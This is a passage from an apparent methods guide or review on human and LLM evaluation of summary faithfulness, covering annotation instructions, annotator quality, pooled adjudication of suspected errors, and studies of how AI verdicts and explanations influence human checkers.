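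Rankings are also efficient. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) points out that picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible comparisons. The study found this method more reliable than ratings for the same number of annotations, though the task was judging how positive or negative words and phrases were. Rankings can show which of four models is better, but not whether a particular summary contains an error, so an evaluator who wants an error rate needs yes/no labels. Even the best method in the table has an alpha of only about 0.3 on individual summaries, which is too low to trust any one verdict.

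A yes/no label gives a wrong drug dose the same mark as a wrong date for a cited study. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors graded errors by their consequences. The researchers tested 18 setups, most of them different ways of prompting GPT-4 to write clinical notes, on 25 consultation transcripts each. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors reviewed each note, marked every sentence that the transcript did not support, and explained why in writing. They also looked for relevant parts of the transcript missing from the note. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience decided.

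The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47 percent). They graded 84 of these (44 percent) as major, which is about one major hallucination for every five notes. Fabrications made up 43 percent of the hallucinations, and about 30 percent negated something relevant. The rest mixed up contexts or invented a cause. Omissions were much more common but less often major. The doctors marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences as wrongly left out, and graded 286 of these omissions as major. A faithfulness score would not reflect any of the omissions, because a summary can leave out important information, such as an allergy, and still be faithful.

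The 1.47 percent is an average over very different setups. One setup, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, accounted for 54 of the hallucinations, while a more conventional prompt produced nine. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were testing. Their process gives the senior clinician no reason to look at an error that both doctors missed. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, mentions hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent in this field. Differences in definitions and units probably account for some of that range. The checklist also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

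Severity can also enter the score itself. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, evaluated answers to veterinary questions (not summaries) and kept two judgments apart. One is whether the cited excerpts support a claim. The other is how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong and a vet relied on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The score is

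*S* = 1 − Σ *w*ᵖ(1 − *v*) / Σ *w*ᵖ,

where *w* is the harm rating of a claim and *v* is 1 if the claim has support and 0 if not. The exponent *p* is 2.426, so that if all five harm ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. Suppose the vote and the spring start in the bridge summary each had a harm rating of 4 and the engineer's opposition a 2. With only the spring start unsupported, the score would be 54 percent instead of 67. These weights are a choice and not a measurement, so it is sensible to report the unweighted score as well.

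### Wording the question

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether a source supports a statement by putting "According to" and the source's name in front of it and asking whether a reader would agree with the result. Few people would accept "According to the minutes, work on the bridge starts in spring" if the minutes did not say when work starts. Annotators first say whether they can understand the statement, and judge its support only if they can. Without this first step, a "no" could mean either that the source does not support the statement or that the annotator could not tell what a word like "it" referred to.

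The test still does not specify how much a reader may add to what the source states. In one example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Instructions therefore need to specify whether readers may use arithmetic and common knowledge.

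Instructions to raters also need to say how to treat true statements that the source does not contain. Krishna and colleagues told raters to count them as errors, giving the example of a summary that says apples contain vitamin C when the document never mentions apples. Kartáč and colleagues likewise told their annotators, who were vets and veterinary students, to ignore whether a claim was correct. They also replaced the user's question with a short topic description, because seeing the question made the task harder.

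Annotators need a way to record doubt. In the study by Metropolitansky and Larson, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.68 for claims on which no annotator reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the others, so reports of uncertainty help identify claims that deserve another look. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) gives annotators separate checkboxes for a source that is unreadable and for a claim that is too hard to judge, for instance because the source is too technical. The separate checkboxes make it clear whether a claim needs a better copy of the source or a more knowledgeable annotator.

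Asking annotators for evidence makes their verdicts easier to check. In the Wikipedia study, annotators select up to three source sentences that best support or refute the claim. Ding and colleagues required evidence and a written reason for every "unfaithful" label. This works well for contradictions, since the annotator can point to the conflicting sentence. When a claim adds information that isn't in the source, there is no such sentence, and the annotator can at most describe where they looked.

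In *LongNovel*, annotators had to name the false sentence and explain the error. Agreement was very high, with kappa ranging from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including numbers and causes. But they compared a faulty summary with a clean one, which is much easier than judging a summary on its own.

### Crowd workers, freelancers and experts

Crowd workers are quick to recruit, but a good record on a platform is weak evidence that they can judge faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues tested Mechanical Turk workers who had the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90 percent. Half of the clauses in the test contained a planted error, such as a swapped name or an added "not". The workers were right 62 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and their agreement was poor (kappa 0.15). Freelancers with professional writing experience,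 hired through Upwork, were right 90 percent of the time (kappa 0.71). The researchers tested nine freelancers at $15 to $16.50 an hour and kept the six who scored at least 85 percent. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, most of the crowd workers failed the attention checks, although they too had approval ratings above 90 percent.

Crowd workers can still produce useful results on a simpler task. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked them to judge one randomly chosen sentence per summary and showed them only the nine most similar sentences from the source. Workers first had to pass a test of finding factual errors, and only 15 percent did. Three workers judged each sentence. The researchers also mixed in summaries with known answers and replaced all the work of anyone who did badly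 on them. The resulting factuality rates correlated highly with those from professional annotators who had read complete summaries and articles.

That makes this method suitable for comparing systems that summarize news. It does not show that the workers judged particular sentences correctly, and nine source sentences would rarely be enough to check claims about a novel.

Domain experts understand material that other annotators cannot, such as the drug names in a clinical note, but their labels can still be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check claims in research reports written by AI systems. Each expert had published in the relevant field, picked the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. They labeled only 60.8 percent of the hidden test claims correctly. Their task was harder than checking a summary,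 because the evidence could be anywhere in the scientific literature, not just in one supplied document. The freelancers' 90 percent came from an easier test with planted errors, so the two figures do not show that freelancers are better than experts.

It makes sense to test any annotators on claims that have known answers and resemble the ones they will judge. Asgari and colleagues did something similar even with doctors, who had to complete a short course and answer every question about it correctly before they could start. Careful readers who pass such a test should be enough for town council minutes, but clinical notes need clinicians who pass it.

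### A specimen instruction

The following instruction for the bridge summary combines several of these choices. People judge one claim at a time, using the "according to" test.

> Read all of the minutes first. You will then see the summary and one claim from it. If the claim's meaning is unclear, write down what is unclear and go to the next claim. Otherwise, put "According to the minutes" in front of the claim, and answer yes only if the minutes say all of it or leave no reasonable doubt about it. You may do simple arithmetic, but do not use anything else you know about the town, even if you are sure it is true. If you answered yes, copy the sentence that supports the claim. If you answered no, write "contradicts" and copy the conflicting sentence, or write "adds" and say what you searched for. Whether you answered yes or no, then suppose the claim is wrong, and mark it "major" if a resident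 who believed it could make a serious mistake and "minor" otherwise. Tick "unsure" if you found it hard to decide, but give an answer anyway.

An annotator who follows it might fill in the form like this:

| Claim | Answer | Reason | If wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted 5-4 to delay the bridge repair. | Yes | The minutes record the vote. | Major | |
| The council's engineer opposed the delay. | No, adds | The engineer warned that waiting would double the cost. Searched for "engineer", "oppose" and "recommend" and found no opinion on the delay. | Minor | ✓ |
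| Work on the bridge repair starts in spring. | No, adds | Searched for "spring", "start" and the names of months and found no date. | Major | |

The second answer depends on the words "no reasonable doubt". Kartáč and colleagues also accept claims that a reader can reasonably infer from the source. Under that wording, the same annotator could answer yes, and the summary's score would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

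## Errors that annotators miss and how a second review finds them

Careful annotators overlook errors even when instructions are clear, and several can overlook the same one. To catch these errors, evaluators have borrowed a method from search-engine testing. They collect every suspected error that a person or program has flagged, and an adjudicator rules on each. This finds many errors that a single round of labels misses, but it can be hard to tell how many of the extra ones are real.

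### Missed errors in short stories

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three language models summarize each of 32 amateur stories from Reddit, which averaged under 800 words. Three groups of people then checked the same 96 summaries in different ways.

In one group, three freelancers from Upwork labelled every sentence and explained each error they marked. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, labelled whole summaries and then discussed their disagreements until they settled them all, which took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46 percent of the labels. In the last group, three new freelancers responded to each possible error in a list written by GPT-4 before labelling the summary. The prompt required GPT-4 to name an inconsistency in every case,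 so many of its suggestions were wrong.

The researchers then merged the labels. They accepted every error that the first freelancers or the experts had found, but reviewed the findings of the GPT-4-assisted group and threw out the false ones. The merged list had 60 unfaithful summaries.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Found by this method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 |
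| Experts, with discussion | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 |

The first freelancers labeled 63.5 percent of the summaries faithful, compared with 37.5 percent under the merged labels. They missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries even though they agreed almost perfectly with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.85). Agreement only shows that people gave the same answers, which can happen when they all skim over the same detail.

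The missed errors tend to be obvious once someone points them out. In one story, a man spends Valentine's Day preparing to kill a woman and eat her heart. A summary says he "dreams of finding love", and the annotators who labeled it sentence by sentence missed the error. In another story, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her a Karen. The summary says the same man did both, and only the GPT-4-assisted group caught the mistake.

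That group found the most errors but also raised the most false alarms. It flagged 65 summaries, and the researchers rejected 15 of those flags. In one case, GPT-4's output convinced the freelancers that a character called Hope was not a victim of a curse because the curse was aimed at her father, although Hope says in the story that the curse condemned her to the life she leads.

The researchers who built the merged list had also served as the experts, and nobody outside the project checked it. They accepted all of their own findings, so the experts could not have any false alarms under the merged labels, which affects comparisons with automatic checkers. Switching from the first freelancers' labels to the merged ones raised the experts' balanced accuracy from 69 to 86 percent and lowered that of GPT-4, checking one claim at a time, from 67 to 65 percent. Some of the experts' gain comes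 from judging their own findings, but some comes from real errors they had found that were scored as mistakes under the freelancers' incomplete labels.

### Pooling the suspected errors

Pooling annotators' flags keeps errors that only one annotator noticed, which a majority vote would discard. Suppose two annotators and an LLM judge check the bridge summary. One annotator passes all three claims, the other flags the spring start, and the judge flags both the spring start and the engineer's opposition. A majority vote would pass the engineer claim, which has only one flag out of three. With pooling, both flagged claims go to an adjudicator, who reads the reasons for each flag, goes back to the minutes and makes a ruling that replaces the earlier labels. Nobody flagged the 5-4 vote, so it counts as supported without further review.

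An adjudicator may also need a way to mark a dispute as having no right answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) had two people review cases in which automatic checkers disagreed with a dataset's labels. They sorted the cases into wrong labels, checker mistakes and ambiguous claims, and the ambiguous claims went into a separate dataset. Each case took about four minutes.

Pooling comes from the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), which test search engines on shared collections of documents. To score a search engine, the organizers need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but the collections are far too large for people to read. Relevant documents are so rare that a random sample small enough for people to read would probably contain none. The solution, which *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) credits to the information scientists Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen,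 is to combine the top results of many different search engines. Search engines are designed to put relevant documents at the top of their results, so the combined set should include most of them.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe how pooling worked for a collection built in 1999. The collection had about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, or about 26 million query-document pairs. The organizers pooled the top 100 results from each of 71 sets of search results, and assessors judged the resulting 86,830 pairs. All other pairs were treated as irrelevant.

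Under pooling, a new search engine gets no credit for finding relevant documents outside the pool. Voorhees and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having assessors judge 3,842 more documents from five newer searches and from old ones that had not contributed to the pool. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of the search engines barely changed. But the 1999 pool was unusually deep and varied, and it included searches that people had refined by hand.

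Other pools are less complete. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested six families of search models, leaving out the documents that only one family had found and repeating this for each family. This put 19 pairs of models in the wrong order across three datasets but caused no such errors on a fourth. Judging the documents each new model found before scoring that model corrected all 19 errors.

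If a new faithfulness checker detects a real error that nobody had flagged, the detection will count as a false alarm under the existing labels. Evaluators therefore need to send a new checker's flags to the adjudicator before they score the checker.

### Medical chatbot answers

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, September 2026) used pooling on 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. Of these answers, 140 came from a model prompted to insert an error. The answers have no source document, so annotators judged them against medical knowledge, which tests factual accuracy rather than faithfulness.

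The 20 annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. They judged the answers in sections, which were usually paragraphs or list items. At least two people judged each of 1,741 sections that made some claim. They disagreed about 402 of these and unanimously found an error in only six. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, then checked the sections and gave a reason for each verdict. The pool for adjudication had 834 sections:

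| Why the section was in the pool | Sections |
|---|---|
| The annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge flagged it | 389 |
| It should have contained an inserted error, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
| Annotators flagged it and the judge did not | 8 |

Two kinds of adjudicator reviewed every section. General practitioners relied on what they already knew, while fact-checkers had to look for evidence online. The practitioners found errors in 692 sections (83 percent) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71 percent).

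Cecil and Freedman combined these rulings with the annotators' unanimous labels that nobody had questioned. They then scored individual annotators and the LLM judge against the combined labels. For comparison, the last row of the table uses only the annotators' unanimous labels, with no adjudication.

| Labels used as the right answers | Who is scored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With practitioners' rulings | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
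| With practitioners' rulings | LLM judge | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' rulings | One annotator | 75% | 20% |
| With fact-checkers' rulings | LLM judge | 90% | 80% |
| Without adjudication | LLM judge | 2% | 83% |

The 2 percent comes from the unanimous labels, which marked only six errors. The judge found five of them but also flagged at least 190 sections that every annotator had passed, and these all counted as false alarms. The adjudicators decided that most of the judge's flags were right, so anyone who relied on the unanimous labels would have wrongly dismissed it as useless.

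The recall of about 20 percent probably understates how well the annotators did, because some of the errors they "missed" were outside their task. Their instructions exempted them from verifying references and did not list missing information as an error to mark, but adjudicators sometimes counted problems of both kinds. Of the sections that practitioners ruled wrong, 21 percent had a comment about a citation and 22 percent had one about missing information.

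Annotators with medical training still missed errors. Measured against the practitioners' rulings, the medical professionals had a recall of 12 percent, the students 22 percent and the AI researchers 37 percent. The groups saw different sections, so these figures are not directly comparable. Part of the gap may also be because the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals did not.

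Annotators also missed errors because they judged each answer as a whole. Most of the longer answers they had rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section, much as *Averaging Bias* would predict.

Cecil and Freedman also tried their method on MedExpert, a dataset of medical chatbot answers that experts had annotated. Practitioners reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but that counted as correct in the dataset, and found errors in 51 (78 percent). Some of these errors were minor or not really medical, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, and the dataset's creators may not have meant to count such errors.

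### When 85 percent agreement means very little

The annotators in this study agreed on 85 percent of their paired judgments, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. The counts below show why the two figures differ. Each pair is two annotators' labels for the same section.

| Labels from two annotators | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both found no error | 10,859 |
| Both found an error | 313 |
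| One found an error and the other did not | 2,045 |

The annotators found an error in only about 10 percent of their judgments, so they would have agreed on 81.8 percent of pairs by chance. They agreed on 84.5 percent, which is 2.7 of the possible 18.2 points above chance, for a chance-corrected agreement of 0.15.

Almost all of the agreement was on sections that neither annotator flagged. When one annotator flagged a section, the other also flagged it only 23 percent of the time, which is a more useful figure than overall agreement when the purpose of the evaluation is to find errors.

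The adjudicators had the opposite problem, because nearly everything they saw contained an error. When two practitioners reviewed the same section, they agreed 81 percent of the time, but alpha was 0.05. Low values like these are a reason not to treat one adjudicator's ruling as final, though they don't prove that the rulings are bad. Practitioners agreed with fact-checkers 73 percent of the time. In one case, a chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever could cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. The practitioner accepted this as a possible complication, but the fact-checker searched hospital websites, found no mention of it and ruled that it was made up.

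### Whether the LLM judge sways the result

Almost half the sections in the pool were flagged only by GPT-5. Adjudicators read GPT-5's comments on what was wrong with these sections before making their final rulings, and those rulings were then used to score GPT-5. Its score could be too high because it chose many of the errors that count, or because its comments persuaded adjudicators to see errors that weren't there.

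Cecil and Freedman acknowledge both risks. To test the first, they ran GPT-5 nine more times and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without sending the new flags to adjudicators.

| Judge | Recall, practitioners' rulings | Recall, fact-checkers' rulings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 run | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| New GPT-5 runs (median) | 67% | 74% | 81–82% |
| New Gemini runs (median) | 59% | 65% | 81–83% |

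The new runs did worse than the original but still found about three times as many of the known errors as a single annotator. Their measured precision may be too low, since some of their "false alarms" could be real errors that nobody has reviewed. This test does not remove the advantage entirely, because all the runs used the same prompt and hundreds of the known errors were raised only by GPT-5. Another LLM is likely to notice many of the same things.

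Persuasion is harder to rule out. The adjudicators did not know whether a comment came from a person or a model, so they could not favour either. Before considering the comments, practitioners gave a first opinion, which was "error" in 65 percent of cases. Another 20 percent changed to "error" afterwards, so most of the errors did not depend on a change of mind.

The procedure was still biased towards finding errors. Practitioners read in the opening question that some reviewers had noticed issues with the section. If they saw no error or were unsure, the follow-up asked for their view "assuming the comments are correct", which is close to asking them to agree. They could also change their first answer afterwards, so the 65 percent may include some opinions influenced by the comments.

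Some of the changes were clearly improvements. For example, a chatbot had listed ulcerative colitis among the causes of greasy stools. The practitioner saw nothing wrong until reading GPT-5's comment that the disease is limited to the colon and does not usually cause them. The practitioner agreed and explained that the body absorbs fat much higher up in the gut.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found a similar pattern when testing the faithfulness of news summaries. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two datasets that experts had already labelled: SummEval and QAGS-C, the latter from Wang and colleagues' study. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on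 QAGS-C (71 percent) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87 percent).

This suggests that the original labels had missed errors, but the comparison was uneven. The adjudicators saw a written reason from each model and any words it marked as unsupported, but no explanation for the human label. When the original label was "faithful" and at least one model flagged an error, the adjudicators found an error in 72 of 78 cases. They did not always agree with the models, though. GPT-5 Mini differed from both Gemini and the original label in 22 cases, usually because it flagged no error, and the adjudicators agreed with it in only four.

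The adjudicators also worked from their own definitions of hallucination. If they could not agree, the final label came from a vote that included both models' verdicts. They reviewed only conflicts, so a summary with an error stayed labeled as correct if the annotators and both models had all missed the error.

Such reviews do not always favor the model. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert settled 85 disputes between human reviewers and GPT-5-mini over the quality of published studies. After reading justifications from both sides, the expert agreed with the human in 47 percent of cases and the model in 31 percent, and took a position in between in the rest. The task is too different from checking summaries to show that presenting both justifications caused this result, but doing so is an easy precaution.

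An LLM's suggestions can change people's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers sort quotes from community conversations by theme. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions often adopted them, and the LLM looked significantly more accurate when it was scored against their labels. Many of the quotes had more than one reasonable label, and the workers saw the suggestions before judging the quotes themselves. Adjudicators who have a source to check and have already committed to an answer should be harder to sway.

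*DeepFact* measured this using 143 claims with known answers. Experts who were checking research reports against the scientific literature first judged the claims alone. They then saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons on each claim, knowing that both they and the agent could be wrong.

| Before the review | Claims | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | Expert corrected 32 |
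| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | Expert switched to the wrong answer on 4 |
| Both wrong | 16 | Expert corrected none |
| Both right | 64 | Expert kept the right answer on all |

The agent corrected far more mistakes than it caused. Accuracy rose from 61 to 80 percent in this round, and to 91 percent after two more rounds with stronger agents. But when an expert was right and the agent was wrong, the expert adopted the agent's answer about one time in six. The review also didn't help with the 16 claims that the expert and the agent both got wrong, because a review of this kind can't correct a mistake that the second opinion repeats.

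### What a blinded review would add

A blinded review hides information that could bias the adjudicator. TREC's assessors do not know which search engine found a document, and Cecil and Freedman hid the source of each comment. Neither precaution stops an adjudicator from suspecting a section just because someone else flagged it.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an audit of 300 claims, mostly from biographies. The sample included claims that an automatic checker had passed and claims it had flagged, and the two annotators did not see its verdicts. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones, so they considered about a third of its flags false alarms. This checker was not the GPT-5 judge, so the result can't tell us how many of GPT-5's flags were wrong. It shows that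 people can reject a large share of a checker's flags when they judge the claims without seeing its verdicts.

Blinding can also work when the adjudicator needs to see reasons. For one set of disputes over scientific claims, *DeepFact* gave experts one package with the dataset's evidence and another with the model's, without saying where either came from, and the experts chose the better-supported explanation. Atasoy and colleagues could have done something similar by asking a person to write a justification for each original label.

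For a pool like Cecil and Freedman's, a blinded review would mix flagged sections with ones that nobody had questioned. Adjudicators would record a verdict they could not change, then read the comments and give a second one. Comparing the two verdicts would show how much the comments influenced adjudicators, but not whether they helped or misled them, since *STORYSUMM* found real errors that people noticed only after a prompt. To distinguish help from misdirection, evaluators could include some sections with known answers and attach false comments to a few of the correct sections. The share of false comments that adjudicators accepted would measure how easily a persuasive comment can mislead them.

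## Showing annotators evidence from the source

Most of the work in judging a claim is finding the part of the source that bears on it. Ding and colleagues noticed this with their annotators and gave them a tool that highlights likely passages, which reduces searching but leaves the decision to the annotator. A program can also show its verdict on the claim, usually with reasons. This can save most of the work when the verdict is right, but it can mislead the annotator when the verdict is wrong.

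### Highlights in long stories

Krishna and colleagues tested highlights on summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words. They took 100 claims from human-written summaries and altered 50 of them by changing a name or negating a statement. They also edited the rest of each altered summary to match, so that annotators could not spot the error without the story. Annotators then judged the claims with no highlights, with automatic highlights, or with highlights the researchers had picked by hand.

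| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median seconds per claim | Same, first five claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Hand-picked | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights did not improve accuracy, and they saved time only on the first few claims. On those claims, automatic highlights cut the time by about a quarter and hand-picked ones by almost half. Annotators learn the story as they work, so they soon know where to look unless they judge only one or two claims from each source.

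The automatic highlights came from SuperPAL, a tool from 2021. In a separate check on 125 claims, its top three passages included the right sentence only 61 percent of the time, and its top ten 77 percent. This was the best result among the eight tools compared. BM25, a method from the 1990s that ranks passages by shared words, reached 38 percent for the top three.

Better retrieval might not have changed the result, because even the hand-picked highlights did not change accuracy. Annotators without help were already right 93 percent of the time. The altered claims also suited highlighting, since the story usually contains a sentence that conflicts with a changed name or an added "not". When a claim adds something to the source, there is no such sentence to highlight.

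Five annotators who had used automatic highlights on model-written summaries found the highlights most useful when a claim copied the source almost word for word. When a claim seemed to have no support, they had to search the whole document before rejecting it. Most also used keyword searches, and some complained that a highlighted passage left out information such as a character's name.

### Passages, explanations and the full document

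*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which 162 members of the public checked answers that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read and search the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by an LLM. This study too used BM25 to find the paragraphs, so its results don't show how much a current retrieval tool would help.

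The last two columns below are approximate. They follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 98% |

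The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who read explanations were the fastest and accepted almost every answer, including more than half of the wrong ones. In an evaluation meant to find errors, the time saved would not justify missing so many.

The test was harsher than normal use of an LLM judge. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. It sometimes objected anyway. A judge with neutral instructions would flag many of the errors, so the 40 percent figure mainly measures how readily people accept a bad justification when they can't look at the source.

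Passages had the opposite drawback, in that people who saw them rejected about 16 percent of the right answers, compared with 9 percent for people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants may have rejected answers when the passages did not contain enough evidence to confirm them. A retrieval tool that misses the relevant sentence can therefore make a supported claim look unsupported.

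All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On answers that listed several things or summarized a finding, people with the full article did better than people with explanations. They also seemed to do better than people with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### When the machine's verdict is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide the harm that wrong verdicts do. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims written to be hard to verify, half of which were false. The study tested factuality, with Wikipedia as the reference. Crowdworkers with no help were right 59 percent of the time. Those who read ten retrieved paragraphs were right 73 percent of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those who read an explanation by ChatGPT were right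 74 percent of the time and took one minute.

ChatGPT's explanations had the right conclusion for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows results for those claims separately from the rest, even for groups that never saw the explanations.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
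| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations left people less accurate than they were with no help. Adding the passages did not clearly fix this, even though people then spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. Showing arguments for both sides reduced the harm but also removed much of the benefit, because ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but when ChatGPT argued for the claim, it repeated the false ranking as if Wikipedia supported it.

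Each group had only 16 people, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT is obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people still tend to miss those that remain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People often chose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

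Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. But on questions that the model, Claude Sonnet, got wrong on its own, human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, perhaps partly because the assistant had no web search. None of these questions involved checking a summary.

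The best evidence for showing passages without a verdict comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked sentences from chatbot answers against the web. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of an AI assistant's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant was right on 60.5 percent of them, while people without help averaged 69.3 percent.

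Showing people the assistant's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that clearly raised average accuracy, which reached 73.3 percent. When the verdict they had not seen was right, their accuracy was 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference.

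People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were about 85 percent accurate when the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing only a wrong verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy, so people may find a verdict persuasive because of the reasoning or confidence score beside it.

The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. By a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and people were less accurate with the assistant's full output than with no help. Annotators in the story experiment had also stopped needing help, but they were becoming familiar with a particular source as well as the task.

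One recent experiment seems to contradict these findings. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, said that evidence mattered most to their decisions, with or without an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance, and that people often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations. But every participant saw the model's verdict, including those who got no explanation, so the experiment cannot show that verdicts are harmless. It does support making the evidence easy to access.

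### Matching the help to the claim

In the bridge example, one highlighted sentence is enough to confirm a claim that the vote was 5-4 or refute a claim that it was 6-3. The claim about the engineer needs more context, because a remark elsewhere in the minutes could show whether the engineer opposed the delay or was only reporting the cost. For that claim, the tool should highlight the warning within the full minutes rather than show it as a separate excerpt.

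Highlights help least with the claim about a spring start, because the minutes never mention one. A tool can find the passages closest in meaning, but these only show where a date might have appeared. The annotator needs the full document and a search box, and should not reject the claim just because the tool found nothing. Checking a claim about a novel may require the whole book, as the quotations in *FABLES* showed.

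For claims that depend on outside knowledge, the useful passage may be a web page, such as one explaining the green jacket in golf.

An automatic verdict is most useful as a second check. An annotator can confirm an error in seconds if the program quotes a source sentence that conflicts with the claim, but still has to search the source if the program reports that a detail is missing from it.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

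Annotators can have both kinds of help if they see the passages first and the verdict only after recording an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that measures that push people to think for themselves, such as having them decide before they see the AI's advice, reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. Deciding first was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, so it may not work equally well for every annotator.

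Order also mattered in *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product reviews. AI summaries influenced people's opinions more when they appeared before the human-written reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Neither study tested the faithfulness of summaries. The experts in *DeepFact* did judge claims before seeing an AI agent's verdict, but no group saw the verdict first, so that study cannot show how much the order helped. The evidence for judging first is therefore indirect, though it takes little extra effort.

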